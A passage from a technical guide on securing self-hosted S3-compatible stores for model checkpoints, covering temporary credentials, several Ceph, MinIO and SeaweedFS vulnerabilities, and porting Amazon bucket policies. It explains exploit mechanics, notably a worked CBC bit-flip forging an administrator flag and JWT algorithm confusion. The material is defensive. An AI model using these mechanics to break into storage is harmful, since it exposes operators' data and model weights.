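The first command checks that the link works before it expires. Without that check, a 403 from the second command could have another cause. The commands use `-T` because `-d` makes curl add an unsigned `Content-Type` header, which Ceph 20.2.4 rejects for reasons unrelated to this test. If the expired link still works, the server's clock may be slow. A link made with `bad` instead of `good` should fail from the start.

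If a forged upload succeeds, the store needs the fixed version, or the proxy rule until someone can install that version. Even if every test passes, some of the flaws described above could be present. These tests don't reach CVE-2026-41145, because ordinary clients don't put their credentials in the query string of an unsigned-trailer upload, and the tests may not reach the archive function either. For those two flaws, the evidence to look for is a fixed release or a supplier's record of both repairs.

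Published test suites help with compatibility, but including one in Ceph's source code didn't ensure that RGW rejected everything it should. Ceph added s3tests, a broad suite, in versions 20.2.3 and 19.2.7, but 20.2.3 also contained the flaw in upload links.

The tests are most useful when they run automatically against each server, because an upgrade can change what a server accepts and one node may behave differently from the rest. ZeroServices had tested its upgrade only with its own tools, which all signed requests correctly. It now automatically sends every gateway a fixed set of signed and unsigned requests each hour and compares the responses with the expected ones. The company acknowledges that this finds only the kinds of failure it already knows about, so it is also adding an alert for any gateway whose error rate rises above its recent level.

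## Issuing temporary and delegated credentials safely

Even a server that checks every signature correctly will accept a stolen static key until someone disables the key. Parkes and D'Atri use Uber as their example in *Breaking the Static Key Habit*. In 2016, intruders found an AWS credential in the company's source code on GitHub and used it to reach data on about 57 million users and 600,000 drivers.

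A training job's credential is less useful to an attacker who steals it if it expires soon or allows only what the job needs. An STS token can have both limits.

Expiry does little to stop a thief who uses a stolen credential immediately. The shortest lifetime that RGW and AIStor normally accept is 15 minutes, and at 10 Gbit/s a thief can copy the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in about two minutes. Expiry does stop the thief from using the same credential to copy next month's checkpoints. Narrower permissions limit what the thief can copy before the credential expires.

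### From a company login to a store credential

The exchange starts when an identity provider (the program behind a company's single sign-on, such as Keycloak) issues a JSON Web Token (JWT). The token contains a header that names the signature algorithm, a set of claims, and a signature. The claims include who the holder is (`sub`), which application the token is for (`aud`) and when it expires (`exp`).

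Ceph uses Amazon's name for the exchange, `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`. It works like this in RGW:

1. An administrator registers the identity provider and creates a role, which is a set of permissions that users can borrow. The role's trust policy specifies which claims a JWT must contain, such as a particular `aud`.
2. A client sends RGW its JWT, the role's name, a name for the session, a lifetime and, optionally, a session policy.
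3. RGW checks the JWT's signature, and compares its claims with the trust policy.
4. RGW returns an access key ID, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time.
5. The client signs ordinary S3 requests with the new secret key and includes the session token in each one.

With Amazon's Python library, the second step looks like this:

```
creds = sts.assume_role_with_web_identity(
    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam:::role/Checkpoints",
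    RoleSessionName="eval-run-17",
    DurationSeconds=900,
    Policy=session_policy,
    WebIdentityToken=jwt)["Credentials"]
```

The session policy is a JSON document that can only take permissions away. Suppose the role allows reading and writing everything in the `checkpoints` bucket, and the session policy allows reading and deleting files under `run-17/`. The resulting credential can only read files under `run-17/`. It can't delete them, because the role doesn't allow that.

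The client that exchanges a JWT for temporary credentials also decides whether to include a session policy. If a training job holds the JWT, an intruder on its machine can repeat the exchange without a session policy and get everything the role allows. A session policy therefore protects against a compromised job only if another program, such as the cluster's scheduler, makes the exchange and gives the job only the temporary credentials. Otherwise, the limits should be set in the role's permissions.

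Organisations without an identity provider can use a simpler exchange called `AssumeRole`. The job keeps a static key for a user who has no access to data and can only assume a role. Parkes and D'Atri acknowledge that this is still a static key, but argue that a thief would also have to know which role to assume. That is a weak barrier, because the role's name is probably in the same script as the key. A stronger argument is that RGW logs the role and session name, so an administrator can see which job made a request.

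### How a Ceph user could edit their own token

RGW's session token contains the holder's permissions. Until August 2026, RGW encrypted the token with AES-128 in CBC mode, which hides the contents but doesn't detect changes to them. This flaw, CVE-2026-39944, let the holder of any valid token become an RGW administrator.

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and CBC (cipher block chaining) makes each block depend on the one before. To decrypt block number i, RGW calculates:

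```
P_i = D(C_i) XOR C_(i-1)
```

Here `C_i` is the encrypted block, `D` is AES decryption with the secret key, and `P_i` is the readable result. XOR compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. An attacker without the key can't calculate `D`, but does have the previous encrypted block, `C_(i-1)`, because it is part of the token. The formula uses that block directly in the XOR, so flipping one of its bits flips the same bit of `P_i`.

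A toy version with blocks of one byte shows the effect. The first block contains the letter J and the second an administrator flag, which is 0 for an ordinary user. The fixed starting value, `C_0`, is `00110101`. The attacker flips the last bit of `C_1` and leaves `C_2` alone:

| Value | Original token | Altered token |
|---|---|---|
| `C_1` | `11010010` | `11010011` |
| `D(C_1)` | `01111111` | `00100110` |
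| `P_1 = D(C_1) XOR C_0` | `01001010` (J) | `00010011` (scrambled) |
| `D(C_2)` | `11010010` | `11010010` |
| `P_2 = D(C_2) XOR C_1` | `00000000` (not an administrator) | `00000001` (administrator) |

The flag is now 1, but the change also scrambled the first block, because the altered `C_1` decrypts to an unrelated value. In a real token, each such change scrambles 16 bytes, so the attack works only if RGW still accepts the damaged token.

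According to OpenCVE (2026), an attacker could alter the account type, the permission type and the administrator flag. Setting the administrator flag made RGW skip all of its checks on what a user may do, so an attacker could read, replace or delete every checkpoint in the store. If the token had held only a random reference to permissions stored on the server, an altered token would not have matched any stored permissions.

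The attacker needed a valid token, however limited, and a way to reach the S3 interface. STS also had to be enabled through Ceph's `rgw_s3_auth_use_sts` setting, which is off by default. Unlike the related flaw in CephX (CVE-2025-30156), this one did not require the attacker to watch anyone else's traffic or have access to Ceph's internal network.

McTaggart announced the flaw with a severity score of 8.5. A later revision of the public record reclassified the attack as easy to carry out, which raised the score to 8.8. The revision also retitled the record "Ceph: CephX AES Authentication error", so an administrator who reads only titles might not realise that it concerns S3 users. The record listed no known attacks as of 28 August.

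Authenticated encryption prevents this kind of tampering by adding a tag, a short value calculated from the data with a secret key. The server recalculates the tag and rejects the token if the two differ. An attacker who flips a bit can't calculate the tag that the altered token would need. OpenStack's *OSSN-0108* describes the cipher that Ceph adopted for CephX, which uses a 192-bit tag. A random guess has about a 1 in 6 × 10^57 chance of matching it.

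Ceph 19.2.6 and 20.2.4 fix the flaw. Before upgrading, operators can block it by turning off STS, but jobs that depend on temporary credentials will fail. An attacker who became an administrator may have created ordinary users, whose keys would still work after the upgrade. On the 20.x releases, `radosgw-admin user info` prints each key's creation date, which makes unexpected keys easier to find.

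Authenticated encryption doesn't help if someone steals `rgw_sts_key`, the secret that all the gateways use to make their tokens. It's easy to set this key to the wrong length, because Ceph's documentation specifies 16 hexadecimal characters but recommends `openssl rand -hex 16`, which prints 32. Parkes and D'Atri use `openssl rand -hex 8`, which prints 16, and warn that a key of the wrong length can make the exchange fail without a clear error.

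### Identity tokens with no signature

An attacker can also start the exchange with a JWT that the identity provider never issued. In CVE-2024-48916, RGW accepted JWTs whose header gave the algorithm as `none`. The JWT standard allows this value for tokens protected in some other way. RGW didn't check a signature on these tokens, so anyone could write their own claims.

The role's trust policy offered no protection because the attacker wrote the claims it tested. The attacker still had to know a role's name and which claims its policy would accept to get that role's permissions.

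A penetration tester found the flaw in a system that used Keycloak. McTaggart (2024), in *CVE-2024-48916 ceph*, reported it to Red Hat on 1 November, and Red Hat released a fix on 11 December. The public record came out more than seven months later, on 30 July 2025. cvelogic's copy, *CVE-2024-48916*, lists Ceph 19.2.3 and earlier as affected. The Ceph project itself had no known fixed version at that point.

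IBM (2026) recommends upgrading its Ceph product to "7.1z4 or later" but also lists 8.0z0 to 8.0z3 as affected, so someone running 8.0z2 could wrongly conclude that their release is unaffected.

### MinIO's client secret as a signing key

MinIO had a different flaw involving JWT signing algorithms, CVE-2026-33322. An identity provider normally signs JWTs with a private key, and the store checks them with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. JWTs can also use an HMAC, where the same secret creates and checks the signature.

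MinIO accepted both kinds. According to Pigsty's *CVE-2026-33322*, it also included its OIDC client secret among the keys it used to check signatures. OIDC (OpenID Connect) is the login protocol, and the client secret is the password the store uses to identify itself to the provider. Anyone who knew this secret could sign a JWT with it and claim to be any user.

Exploiting MinIO's algorithm confusion flaw required the client secret, whereas in the better-known kind of algorithm confusion the attacker uses the provider's public key as the HMAC secret and needs no secret information. Many people may have had MinIO's client secret, however. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-33322* (2026), which reproduces MinIO's advisory, notes that client secrets often appear in mobile apps, build systems and shared configuration files. The credential leak that MinIO fixed in 2023 also exposed the client secret, so a cluster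 that replaced its root password after that leak but kept its client secret could still be open to the same intruder.

A forged JWT could give the attacker full administrator rights because MinIO can take the name of the user's policy from a claim in the token. AIStor also supports a fixed role policy, which gives every user who logs in through a provider the same permissions. With a fixed policy, a forged claim shouldn't be able to select a stronger one.

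The flaw affects every open-source MinIO release from `RELEASE.2022-11-08T05-27-07Z` onwards. MinIO fixed it only in AIStor, in `RELEASE.2026-03-17T21-25-16Z`, and SILO fixed it in April. SILO's developers first kept HMAC as an option for compatibility but later removed it, so SILO now accepts only public-key signatures. A store that can't be upgraded needs a new client secret that few people can read.

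### Guessing passwords through the token service

MinIO can also issue temporary credentials to people who log in with a username and password from a company's LDAP directory. In CVE-2026-33419, fixed in the same AIStor release, the error message for this login showed whether a username existed, and the server didn't limit the number of attempts.

Each weakness made the other worse. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 likely names, of which 200 are real, and wants to try 100 common passwords. Trying every password with every name takes a million attempts. If the errors reveal which names are real, the attacker needs only 10,000 attempts to find those names and 20,000 to try the passwords on them. At 100 attempts per second, this cuts the time from nearly three hours to five minutes.

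CVE-2026-33419 affects all open-source MinIO releases with LDAP configured. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-33419* (2026) lists MinIO's workarounds: limiting the rate of login requests at a proxy, restricting who can reach the token service, and having the directory lock accounts after repeated failures. The proxy's rate limit should also count requests that name the action in their body, where STS clients commonly put it. Locking accounts doesn't hide which usernames exist, and it lets an attacker deliberately lock out a training job's account.

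A rate limit per network address fails if clients can fake their address, and it can block legitimate jobs if hundreds of them share one address. SILO fixed the flaw in April and strengthened the limits again two months later, according to Pigsty's *SILO 20260618 Released* (2026).

### Restricted keys that could get more access

Three flaws in MinIO let someone with a restricted access key or an ordinary user's login gain broader permissions:

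| Flaw | What the holder could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-24842 | Create an access key belonging to root or another administrator | `RELEASE.2022-04-12T06-55-35Z` |
| CVE-2024-24747 | Replace the policy on their own key with a broader one | `RELEASE.2024-01-31T20-20-33Z` |
| CVE-2025-62506 | Create a second key without the first one's restrictions | `RELEASE.2025-10-15T17-29-55Z` |

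The first was the most powerful because it let any user get root's permissions. In the other two, the key could regain only the permissions of its parent, the user it belonged to.

An access key limited to one bucket can still give access to the whole store. In OSV's *GHSA-xx8w-mq23-29g4* (2024), researchers created such a key under the root user. Its policy covered only S3 actions and didn't deny the administrative rights inherited from root, so anyone holding the key could rewrite its policy and open the whole store. The researchers guessed that 99% of users would write their policies the same way. MinIO's fix requires users to have a specific administrative permission to edit access keys.

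In the 2025 flaw, MinIO similarly treated "not denied" as "allowed". For operations on a user's own account, such as creating a key, it checked only that no policy denied the action. This is convenient for ordinary users, but MinIO applied the same check to restricted keys, as Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-62506* explains. A policy that only allows reading one bucket doesn't deny creating keys, so someone holding a key with that policy could create a new key with no policy and get all of the parent's permissions.

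The flaw also worked with STS tokens, so a token that allowed an hour of read-only access could create an ordinary access key, which doesn't expire unless someone sets an expiry. Amazon blocks one such route. According to AWS, temporary credentials from a web identity exchange can't call two of the operations that issue further tokens.

GitLab also lists a similar flaw from 2021 that let a client change a user's policy with a crafted request. Another, fixed in March 2023, affected only Windows servers and let someone who could upload to a single bucket create an administrator.

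Given this record, it is unwise to rely on a restricted key that belongs to a user with broad permissions. Each training job should have its own user with only the permissions it needs. Any further restrictions on the job's keys are then a second layer, and if they fail, the keys gain very little extra access.

An administrator can also deny those users the action `admin:CreateServiceAccount`. NVD's *CVE-2022-24842 Detail* gives this as the workaround for the first flaw and warns that users then can't create their own keys. A training job doesn't need to create keys. The advisory for the 2025 flaw lists no workaround, but an explicit denial should also have prevented its exploitation, since the faulty code still checked for denials.

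Upgrading doesn't delete keys created through these flaws. Any key that a non-administrator created before the upgrade needs an explanation, including keys belonging to users who log in through LDAP or an identity provider.

### Choosing a lifetime

The products allow very different lifetimes:

| Store | Shortest | If the client doesn't choose | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGW | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour, or up to 12 if the administrator raises the role's limit |
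| AIStor | 15 minutes | Until the JWT expires | 365 days |
| Open-source MinIO | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 365 days |

AIStor lets clients request credentials that last up to a year, and the requested duration overrides the JWT's expiry time, according to MinIO's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. Someone who steals a JWT in its last five minutes can therefore exchange it for a credential that works for a year. Before AIStor's release of 24 July 2026, a JWT with no expiry time produced a credential that never expired. MinIO's last open-source release is older than that change, so administrators who still run it should check that their identity provider includes an `exp` claim in its JWTs.

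AIStor can revoke temporary credentials before they expire if the client labelled them with a "token revocation type" when it requested them. A user can have up to 100 such labels at a time. Giving each job its own label would let an administrator revoke one job's credentials without affecting the others.

One hour is a reasonable default lifetime for a temporary credential, but a 980 GB checkpoint takes about 2.2 hours to upload over a 1 Gbit/s link, so the credential will expire before the upload finishes. Clients send such a file in parts and sign each part separately, so they can renew the credential during the upload. Amazon's Python library can do this automatically with its `RefreshableCredentials` class. This is safer than requesting a 12-hour token, which a thief could use for up to 12 hours.

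### Testing the exchange and the restrictions

The first thing to look at is which algorithm the identity provider uses. With a JWT in the shell variable `JWT`, this prints its header:

```
python3 -c 'import sys, base64
h = sys.stdin.read().split(".")[0]
print(base64.urlsafe_b64decode(h + "==="))' <<< "$JWT"
```

If the header contains `HS256`, the provider uses an HMAC, and logins will probably stop working after an upgrade to a SILO release with the fix. It is better to switch the provider to a public-key algorithm, such as `RS256` or `ES256`, before upgrading.

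An operator can test whether the store checks signatures by exchanging a valid JWT for credentials, then changing a character in the middle of the JWT's third part and trying again. The store should refuse the altered JWT. This doesn't test for the `none` flaw or MinIO's client secret flaw, where the evidence of safety is that the store runs a release with the fix.

A tester can check LDAP logins by entering a wrong password for a test account, then any password for a name that doesn't exist. The two errors should be identical. After a few dozen more failures, the server or proxy should start refusing or delaying attempts. A real person's account is a poor choice because the directory may lock it.

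Testing a restricted MinIO key requires a test user, here called `sts-test`, who can read and write an empty bucket. The file `read-only.json` contains a policy that allows only reading from that bucket. These commands create a key with that policy and set up a connection called `narrow` that uses it:

```
mc admin user svcacct add --policy read-only.json STORE sts-test
mc alias set narrow https://store.example:9000
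```

The first command prints the new key pair and the second prompts for it. Through `narrow`, downloading a file should work and uploading one should fail. Creating another key for `sts-test` or changing the policy on the existing key should also fail. If the server allows either, the key's holder can get all of the user's permissions.

It also helps to try creating a key while logged in as `sts-test` itself. If that fails too, the user was never allowed to create keys, so the restricted key's failure is not evidence that its restrictions work. The whole test needs repeating with a temporary credential, since MinIO's 2025 flaw affected both kinds of credential. Any leftover keys should then be deleted.

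The same idea applies on Ceph to a read-only role, whose temporary credential should not let a client create a user, create a role or change a role's policy. Recent versions of Ceph support the `GetCallerIdentity` request, which returns the role in use and needs no permissions. Calling it first confirms that the client isn't still using a static key from an old configuration file.

### When static keys are safer

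A token service adds code that can fail, and its failures can affect every user at once, whereas a leaked static key usually exposes only what one user can reach. Before August 2026, an organisation that turned on STS in RGW gave everyone with a token a way to become an administrator. Organisations that used only static keys and left STS off were not affected. MinIO's two flaws from March 2026 likewise affected only stores connected to an identity provider or an LDAP directory.

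Static keys leak often, and bots can use them within seconds. By contrast, no attacks using the Ceph token flaw are publicly known, and estimates put the chance of an attack using MinIO's March flaws within 30 days at 0.05% or less. This evidence is limited because a forged login to a private store would look much like a real one, but it favours short-lived tokens wherever the token service still gets fixes. New fixes are still arriving, and Pigsty's *SILO Security Chronicle* lists an October update that covers administrator credentials and the parsing of the keys used to check JWTs.

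On a Ceph release without the August fix, or on the last open-source MinIO, static keys are the better choice until the organisation can upgrade or move. MinIO's narrowing flaws affected static keys too, so each job still needs its own limited user. The keys also need regular replacement. Parkes and D'Atri suggest creating a new key every month and keeping the old one active for another seven days so that running jobs can switch. On that schedule, a stolen key works for at most about 37 days.

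## Translating Amazon S3 access policies to a store that supports only part of them

The access policy determines what a training job's key can do, and the same policy can have different effects on different stores. Many policies are first written for Amazon S3. Red Hat's *Chapter 13. Managing Ceph Object Gateway bucket policies on the dashboard*, for example, describes a web form for editing Ceph bucket policies that links to Amazon's policy generator as a guideline. Ceph supports only part of Amazon's policy language, so a policy that protects a bucket on Amazon may not protect it on Ceph.

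### How Amazon decides a request

Each rule in a policy is called a statement. It can have conditions, such as a range of network addresses, and in a bucket policy it also lists its principals, the users or roles it applies to. A statement affects a request only if every part of it matches.

According to AWS (2025), Amazon refuses every request by default, except those from the account's root user. It then checks all the policies that apply to a request and refuses it if any of them contains a matching Deny, even if other policies allow it. If there is no matching Deny, the request still needs a matching Allow.

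When the user and the bucket are in the same account, that Allow can be in the user's policy (an identity policy) or in the bucket policy, as AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* explains. An administrator who reviews only the users' policies would therefore miss anyone whose access comes from the bucket policy. If the user and the bucket are in different accounts, both accounts must give permission. Permissions boundaries and session policies can reduce what an identity policy grants.

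Access control lists (ACLs) are an older way to attach simple permissions to a bucket or a single object. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* explains that Amazon converts ACLs into policies and evaluates them with the other policies. An ACL can make a single checkpoint public even if no policy mentions that checkpoint.

Amazon S3 has four Block Public Access settings, which override policies and ACLs. Two reject new public ACLs and bucket policies, and the other two stop existing ones from giving the public access. Amazon has turned these settings on and disabled ACLs for all new buckets since April 2023, according to AWS's *Learn how to use two important Amazon S3 security-features*.

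Amazon's Block Public Access settings don't change a bucket's policies, according to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*. A bucket can therefore have a public policy for years while the settings block public access. If an administrator copies that policy to a store without such settings, the new bucket becomes public. Any statement that allows access to the principal `*` needs checking before the move.

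### What each store supports

The table compares open-source MinIO's last release with recent versions of the other stores. "Test" marks behaviour to establish on the running server.

| | MinIO, October 2025 | Ceph RGW 19.2 and 20.2 | Garage 2 | SeaweedFS 4 | RustFS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy types | Identity policies, and bucket policies for anonymous requests | Bucket policies, and identity policies within accounts | None | Identity and bucket policies | Identity and bucket policies |
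| Principals | `*` in bucket policies | Users, roles and accounts | Access keys | Users and roles | Test |
| Actions | Many S3 actions and its own `admin:` actions | Many S3 actions, depending on the release | Read, write and owner | Many S3 actions | Test |
| Condition keys | Include address, HTTPS, time and username | Include address, HTTPS, time and username | None | Include address, HTTPS, time, username and login claims | Test |
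| ACLs | No | Yes, with different presets from Amazon's | No | Yes | Test |
| Public-access block | No | Yes, for each bucket | No | Test | Test |
| Object lock | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupported action or condition key | Rejected when saved | Some condition keys can be saved but never match | No policies to save | Can be saved but never match | Test |

In the open-source **MinIO** server, bucket policies apply only to requests without an access key, which the policy's text doesn't reveal. A copied bucket policy that denies deletion to everyone therefore doesn't stop a trainer whose own policy allows it. Rules for users have to go in identity policies. AIStor needs its own check because MinIO develops it separately. MinIO's *S3 API Compatibility* lists a 501 error for operations that AIStor doesn't implement, but this doesn't show how AIStor handles an unsupported element inside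 a policy.

**Ceph** added user accounts in version 19.2. Before that, each bucket belonged to one user, and administrators controlled sharing mainly through bucket policies and ACLs. An account can own buckets and contain several users, groups and roles, each with identity policies. The account's root user can manage these through Amazon's IAM API. Existing users can stay outside accounts, so one gateway may have users with and without accounts. Moving a user into an account can change how a bucket policy must name that user, so the policy needs retesting after the move.

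Ceph's *Bucket Policies* lists eight condition keys that work for all requests, plus two for requests authenticated by OpenStack's Keystone and some for particular S3 operations. The supported actions depend on the release. Ceph also lacks string interpolation in bucket policies, which fills in values such as a username. On Amazon, one statement can use the path `checkpoints/${aws:username}/*` to give each user access to their own folder, but on Ceph each user needs a separate statement.

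**Garage** has neither ACLs nor policies. Instead, an administrator gives an access key read, write or owner permission on a bucket. Garage's *S3 Compatibility status* says the server returns status 501 for unimplemented operations, so a script that tries to install a bucket policy gets an error. Garage also lacks object versioning. Object lock, which stops stored versions from being deleted for a set time, requires versioning, as NetApp notes in the instructions for its own store.

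**SeaweedFS** supports much of Amazon's policy language but has not always evaluated policies in the same order as Amazon S3. SeaweedFS's *Bucket Policy Engine Integration* (2025) describes a design in which an Allow in the bucket policy bypasses the user's identity policy, including any Deny in it. For anonymous requests, the design checks whether an ACL makes the bucket public before it checks the bucket policy. On a server that still follows this design, a Deny in the bucket policy can't block anonymous access to a bucket with a public ACL.

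SeaweedFS's *S3 Bucket Policies* describes the first rule differently: a bucket policy's Allow takes effect only if the identity policy doesn't deny the action. SeaweedFS changes quickly, so the evaluation order needs testing on the installed version.

### When a condition is ignored or never matches

A store can reject an unsupported element when an administrator saves the policy. This is the safest outcome, provided somebody notices the error. Any previous policy stays in force, so a setup script that ignores the error can leave a bucket public.

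If the store saves the policy, it may later ignore the unsupported condition and apply the rest of the statement. Alternatively, it may find no value for the condition, in which case the statement never matches. The result depends on whether the statement allows or denies access:

| | Store ignores the condition | Statement never matches |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Gives access to too many requests | Gives no access |
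| Deny | Blocks too many requests | Blocks nothing |

Suppose a policy statement lets anyone on the training network download checkpoints. If the store ignores the network condition, anyone who can connect to the store can download them. Another statement might deny requests sent over plain HTTP. If the store has no value for `aws:SecureTransport`, that Deny never matches, and clients can keep sending checkpoints unencrypted.

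Training jobs still work with both of these mistakes, so a successful training run is poor evidence that a policy works. The other two mistakes usually make a legitimate request fail, which somebody is likely to investigate.

AWS treats an ordinary policy condition as false if the request has no value for its key, but treats a negated condition, such as `StringNotLike`, as true. A Deny statement with a negated condition therefore blocks a request that has no value. Developers of other stores can easily miss this exception, and a store that treats every condition with a missing value as false won't apply the Deny to that request.

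Skipping a policy statement because its condition data is missing is safe if the statement is an Allow, but can let a request through if it is a Deny. Developers can overlook this difference, as in a small S3 gateway on Docs.rs whose source code comments describe such a statement as "skipped, never silently allowed".

Commvault's *S3 Bucket Policy Processing* describes the opposite problem in another S3-compatible store. The store evaluates conditions in Allow statements but ignores them in Deny statements. A Deny statement meant to block only outside addresses would therefore also block the training network.

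When someone saves a bucket policy, SeaweedFS checks the overall format and that each action has an S3 prefix. The documented checks don't cover condition keys. A misspelt action such as `s3:DeleteObjct` would pass these checks, and a Deny statement containing it would never match a deletion.

A Deny can also fail when its condition key is spelt correctly. In December 2025, SeaweedFS's code set `s3:authType` for a presigned URL only if the URL contained `AWSAccessKeyId`. That parameter belongs to Amazon's older signature scheme, and SigV4 URLs don't use it. A Deny meant to block presigned URLs by their authentication type would therefore have let SigV4 URLs through.

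That version also added conditions based on an object's tags, but the server looked up the tags only when a client downloaded an object or requested its details. A statement that denied deletion of checkpoints tagged `keep` would not have matched, because the server would have had no tags to compare. SeaweedFS's *S3 Policy Conditions* now includes an example that uses tags to control deletion. Anyone who relies on it should test it by trying to delete an object with each tag value.

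An unsupported element can also become active later. Amazon's public-access check treats a policy as public if it gives everyone an action that Amazon doesn't support, because Amazon might add that action later. Similarly, upgrading a self-hosted store can activate an old Allow statement that nobody removed.

### Bugs in supported policies

A store can fail to enforce policy elements that it supports. In a Red Hat bug report about a May 2024 build of NooBaa, another S3-compatible store, someone denied everyone access to an object and then downloaded it.

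MinIO had a similar flaw in object lock. In the lock's governance mode, users with a particular permission can delete an object before its retention period ends. According to Vulners' *Authentication Bypass*, MinIO didn't properly enforce policies that denied this permission. A user could therefore have deleted a locked checkpoint even if an administrator had denied them the permission.

SeaweedFS also failed to deny access by default. According to SeaweedFS's *Commit Graph*, users created without policies through its identity interface got full access in some configurations, which the developers fixed in May 2026. In another case, SeaweedFS stopped applying group policies after reloading its configuration from memory. If one of those policies denied deletion, SeaweedFS stopped enforcing it without reporting an error.

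Other SeaweedFS flaws let requests bypass the server's permission checks. S3 clients can delete many objects with one request by listing their names in the request body. Before version 4.34, SeaweedFS checked the path in the URL but not the names in the body, according to Red Hat. A user who could write to one bucket could therefore delete objects from another user's bucket.

SeaweedFS 4.40 fixed two more flaws. In the first, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-77611*, changing one object's ACL could overwrite a different object that the user had no permission to change. In the second, a user could present a login token directly to the S3 interface and get a role that its trust policy should have refused them. The token service enforced the policy correctly, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-77298* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An organisation that uses SeaweedFS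 policies to protect checkpoints should run at least version 4.40.

### A checkpoint policy on Amazon

Suppose trainers may write new checkpoints and evaluators may read them. Nobody may delete a checkpoint for 30 days, and the store should refuse requests from outside the training network. A first attempt at an Amazon bucket policy might look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
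    { "Sid": "TrainersWrite", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/trainer"},
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/*" },
    { "Sid": "EvaluatorsRead", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/evaluator"},
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/*" },
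    { "Sid": "EvaluatorsList", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/evaluator"},
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints" },
    { "Sid": "NobodyDeletes", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/*" },
    { "Sid": "TrainingNetworkOnly", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
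      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints",
                   "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/*"],
      "Condition": {"NotIpAddress": {"aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24"}} }
  ]
}
```

Listing needs its own policy statement because it applies to the bucket, while downloading applies to objects. The action's name is also easy to get wrong, since the permission for the `ListObjectsV2` operation is called `s3:ListBucket` (AWS, *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3*).

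The trainers can't read anything under this policy, so a thief with a trainer's key can't download the weights. But a job that restarts after a crash must load its last checkpoint, so it also needs `s3:GetObject` or a separate program that fetches the checkpoint for it.

The policy also fails to meet two requirements. `s3:PutObject` lets trainers overwrite existing checkpoints as well as create new ones, and the `NobodyDeletes` statement has no time limit. A policy condition can compare the current time with a fixed date, but it can't check whether a checkpoint is 30 days old.

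Object lock handles both problems. With versioning, an overwritten checkpoint remains as an older version, and the lock gives each version its own 30 days. These commands create a locked bucket and set the default period:

```
aws s3api create-bucket --bucket checkpoints \
  --object-lock-enabled-for-bucket \
  --endpoint-url https://store.example:9000

aws s3api put-object-lock-configuration --bucket checkpoints \
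  --endpoint-url https://store.example:9000 \
  --object-lock-configuration '{"ObjectLockEnabled": "Enabled",
    "Rule": {"DefaultRetention": {"Mode": "COMPLIANCE", "Days": 30}}}'
```

In compliance mode, no S3 user can shorten the period, including an administrator. Someone who controls the host can still destroy the drives' contents.

An ordinary delete request still succeeds on a locked bucket if the user has permission, because it only adds a marker that hides the object. The `NobodyDeletes` statement prevents this and is worth keeping. A lifecycle rule can still remove old versions after the lock ends, because the server deletes them itself.

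Nobody can delete locked data early to free space. A team that saves a 980 GB checkpoint four times a day needs about 118 TB to hold 30 days of checkpoints. An attacker who steals a trainer's key could also fill the store with locked junk, so the bucket needs a quota.

### Moving the policy to Ceph and SeaweedFS

On Ceph, the principals need new names. For a user outside an account or tenant (a separate group of users and buckets), the first principal becomes `arn:aws:iam:::user/trainer`. The three Allow statements need no other changes. The bucket should belong to an administrative user that no job uses, because a bucket's owner has access to it even if the policy doesn't grant it.

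The network clause has to remain a Deny. In Ceph's *Bug #23831*, a user allowed uploads and deletions from `192.168.0.0/16`, but a computer at a `172.26` address could still do both. An Allow doesn't remove access granted in other ways, such as through ownership of the bucket. A developer recommended a Deny instead.

The address range also has to change. Requests to Amazon normally come from the organisation's public address, while requests to a local store may come from private addresses, such as those in `10.20.0.0/16`. If RGW is behind a proxy, all requests may appear to come from the proxy's address. The Deny then blocks everyone or no one, depending on whether that address is in the range. RGW's `rgw_remote_addr_param` setting can make it read the client's address from a header. This is safe only if clients can't connect to RGW directly and the proxy replaces any address they send in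 that header.

Ceph also accepts requests through the Swift API. Its bucket policies apply to those requests, but how RGW matches Swift users to a policy's principals depends on the login system. If nobody uses Swift, turning it off is simpler than testing a second set of users.

The statements that allow uploads and downloads also carry over to SeaweedFS, with new principal names. Trainers should not also get the older `Write` permission, because SeaweedFS (2025) converts it to both `s3:PutObject` and `s3:DeleteObject`. The `readwrite` role used when setting up a trainer may therefore grant more access than this policy is meant to allow.

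In SeaweedFS, a bucket policy that allows `s3:PutObject` now also allows multipart uploads. Earlier versions refused multipart uploads under such a policy, according to SeaweedFS's *fix(s3): s3:PutObject bucket policy now implicitly allows multipart uploads*. On those versions, a small test file could upload successfully while a real checkpoint failed.

The network clause is much less reliable on SeaweedFS. When a request arrives from a private address, SeaweedFS trusts headers that report the client's address. It first looks for a public address in `X-Forwarded-For`, then falls back to `X-Real-IP`. Office computers usually have private addresses too, so someone in the office who can connect directly to SeaweedFS could use these headers to claim to be on the training network.

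A proxy doesn't necessarily solve this. If it passes a training node's private address only in `X-Forwarded-For`, SeaweedFS skips that address and uses the proxy's own. A firewall that admits only the training network is a better replacement for the clause.

The documentation can also mislead someone who copies from it. A SeaweedFS example titled "Deny access from a specific IP range" combines a Deny with `NotIpAddress`, so it blocks everyone outside the range instead of those inside it.

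This table shows what happens to each requirement, with MinIO and Garage for comparison:

| Requirement | Ceph | SeaweedFS | MinIO | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers write | Rename the principal | Rename the principal | Move to an identity policy | Write permission, which also allows deletion |
| Evaluators read | Rename the principal | Rename the principal | Move to an identity policy | Read permission |
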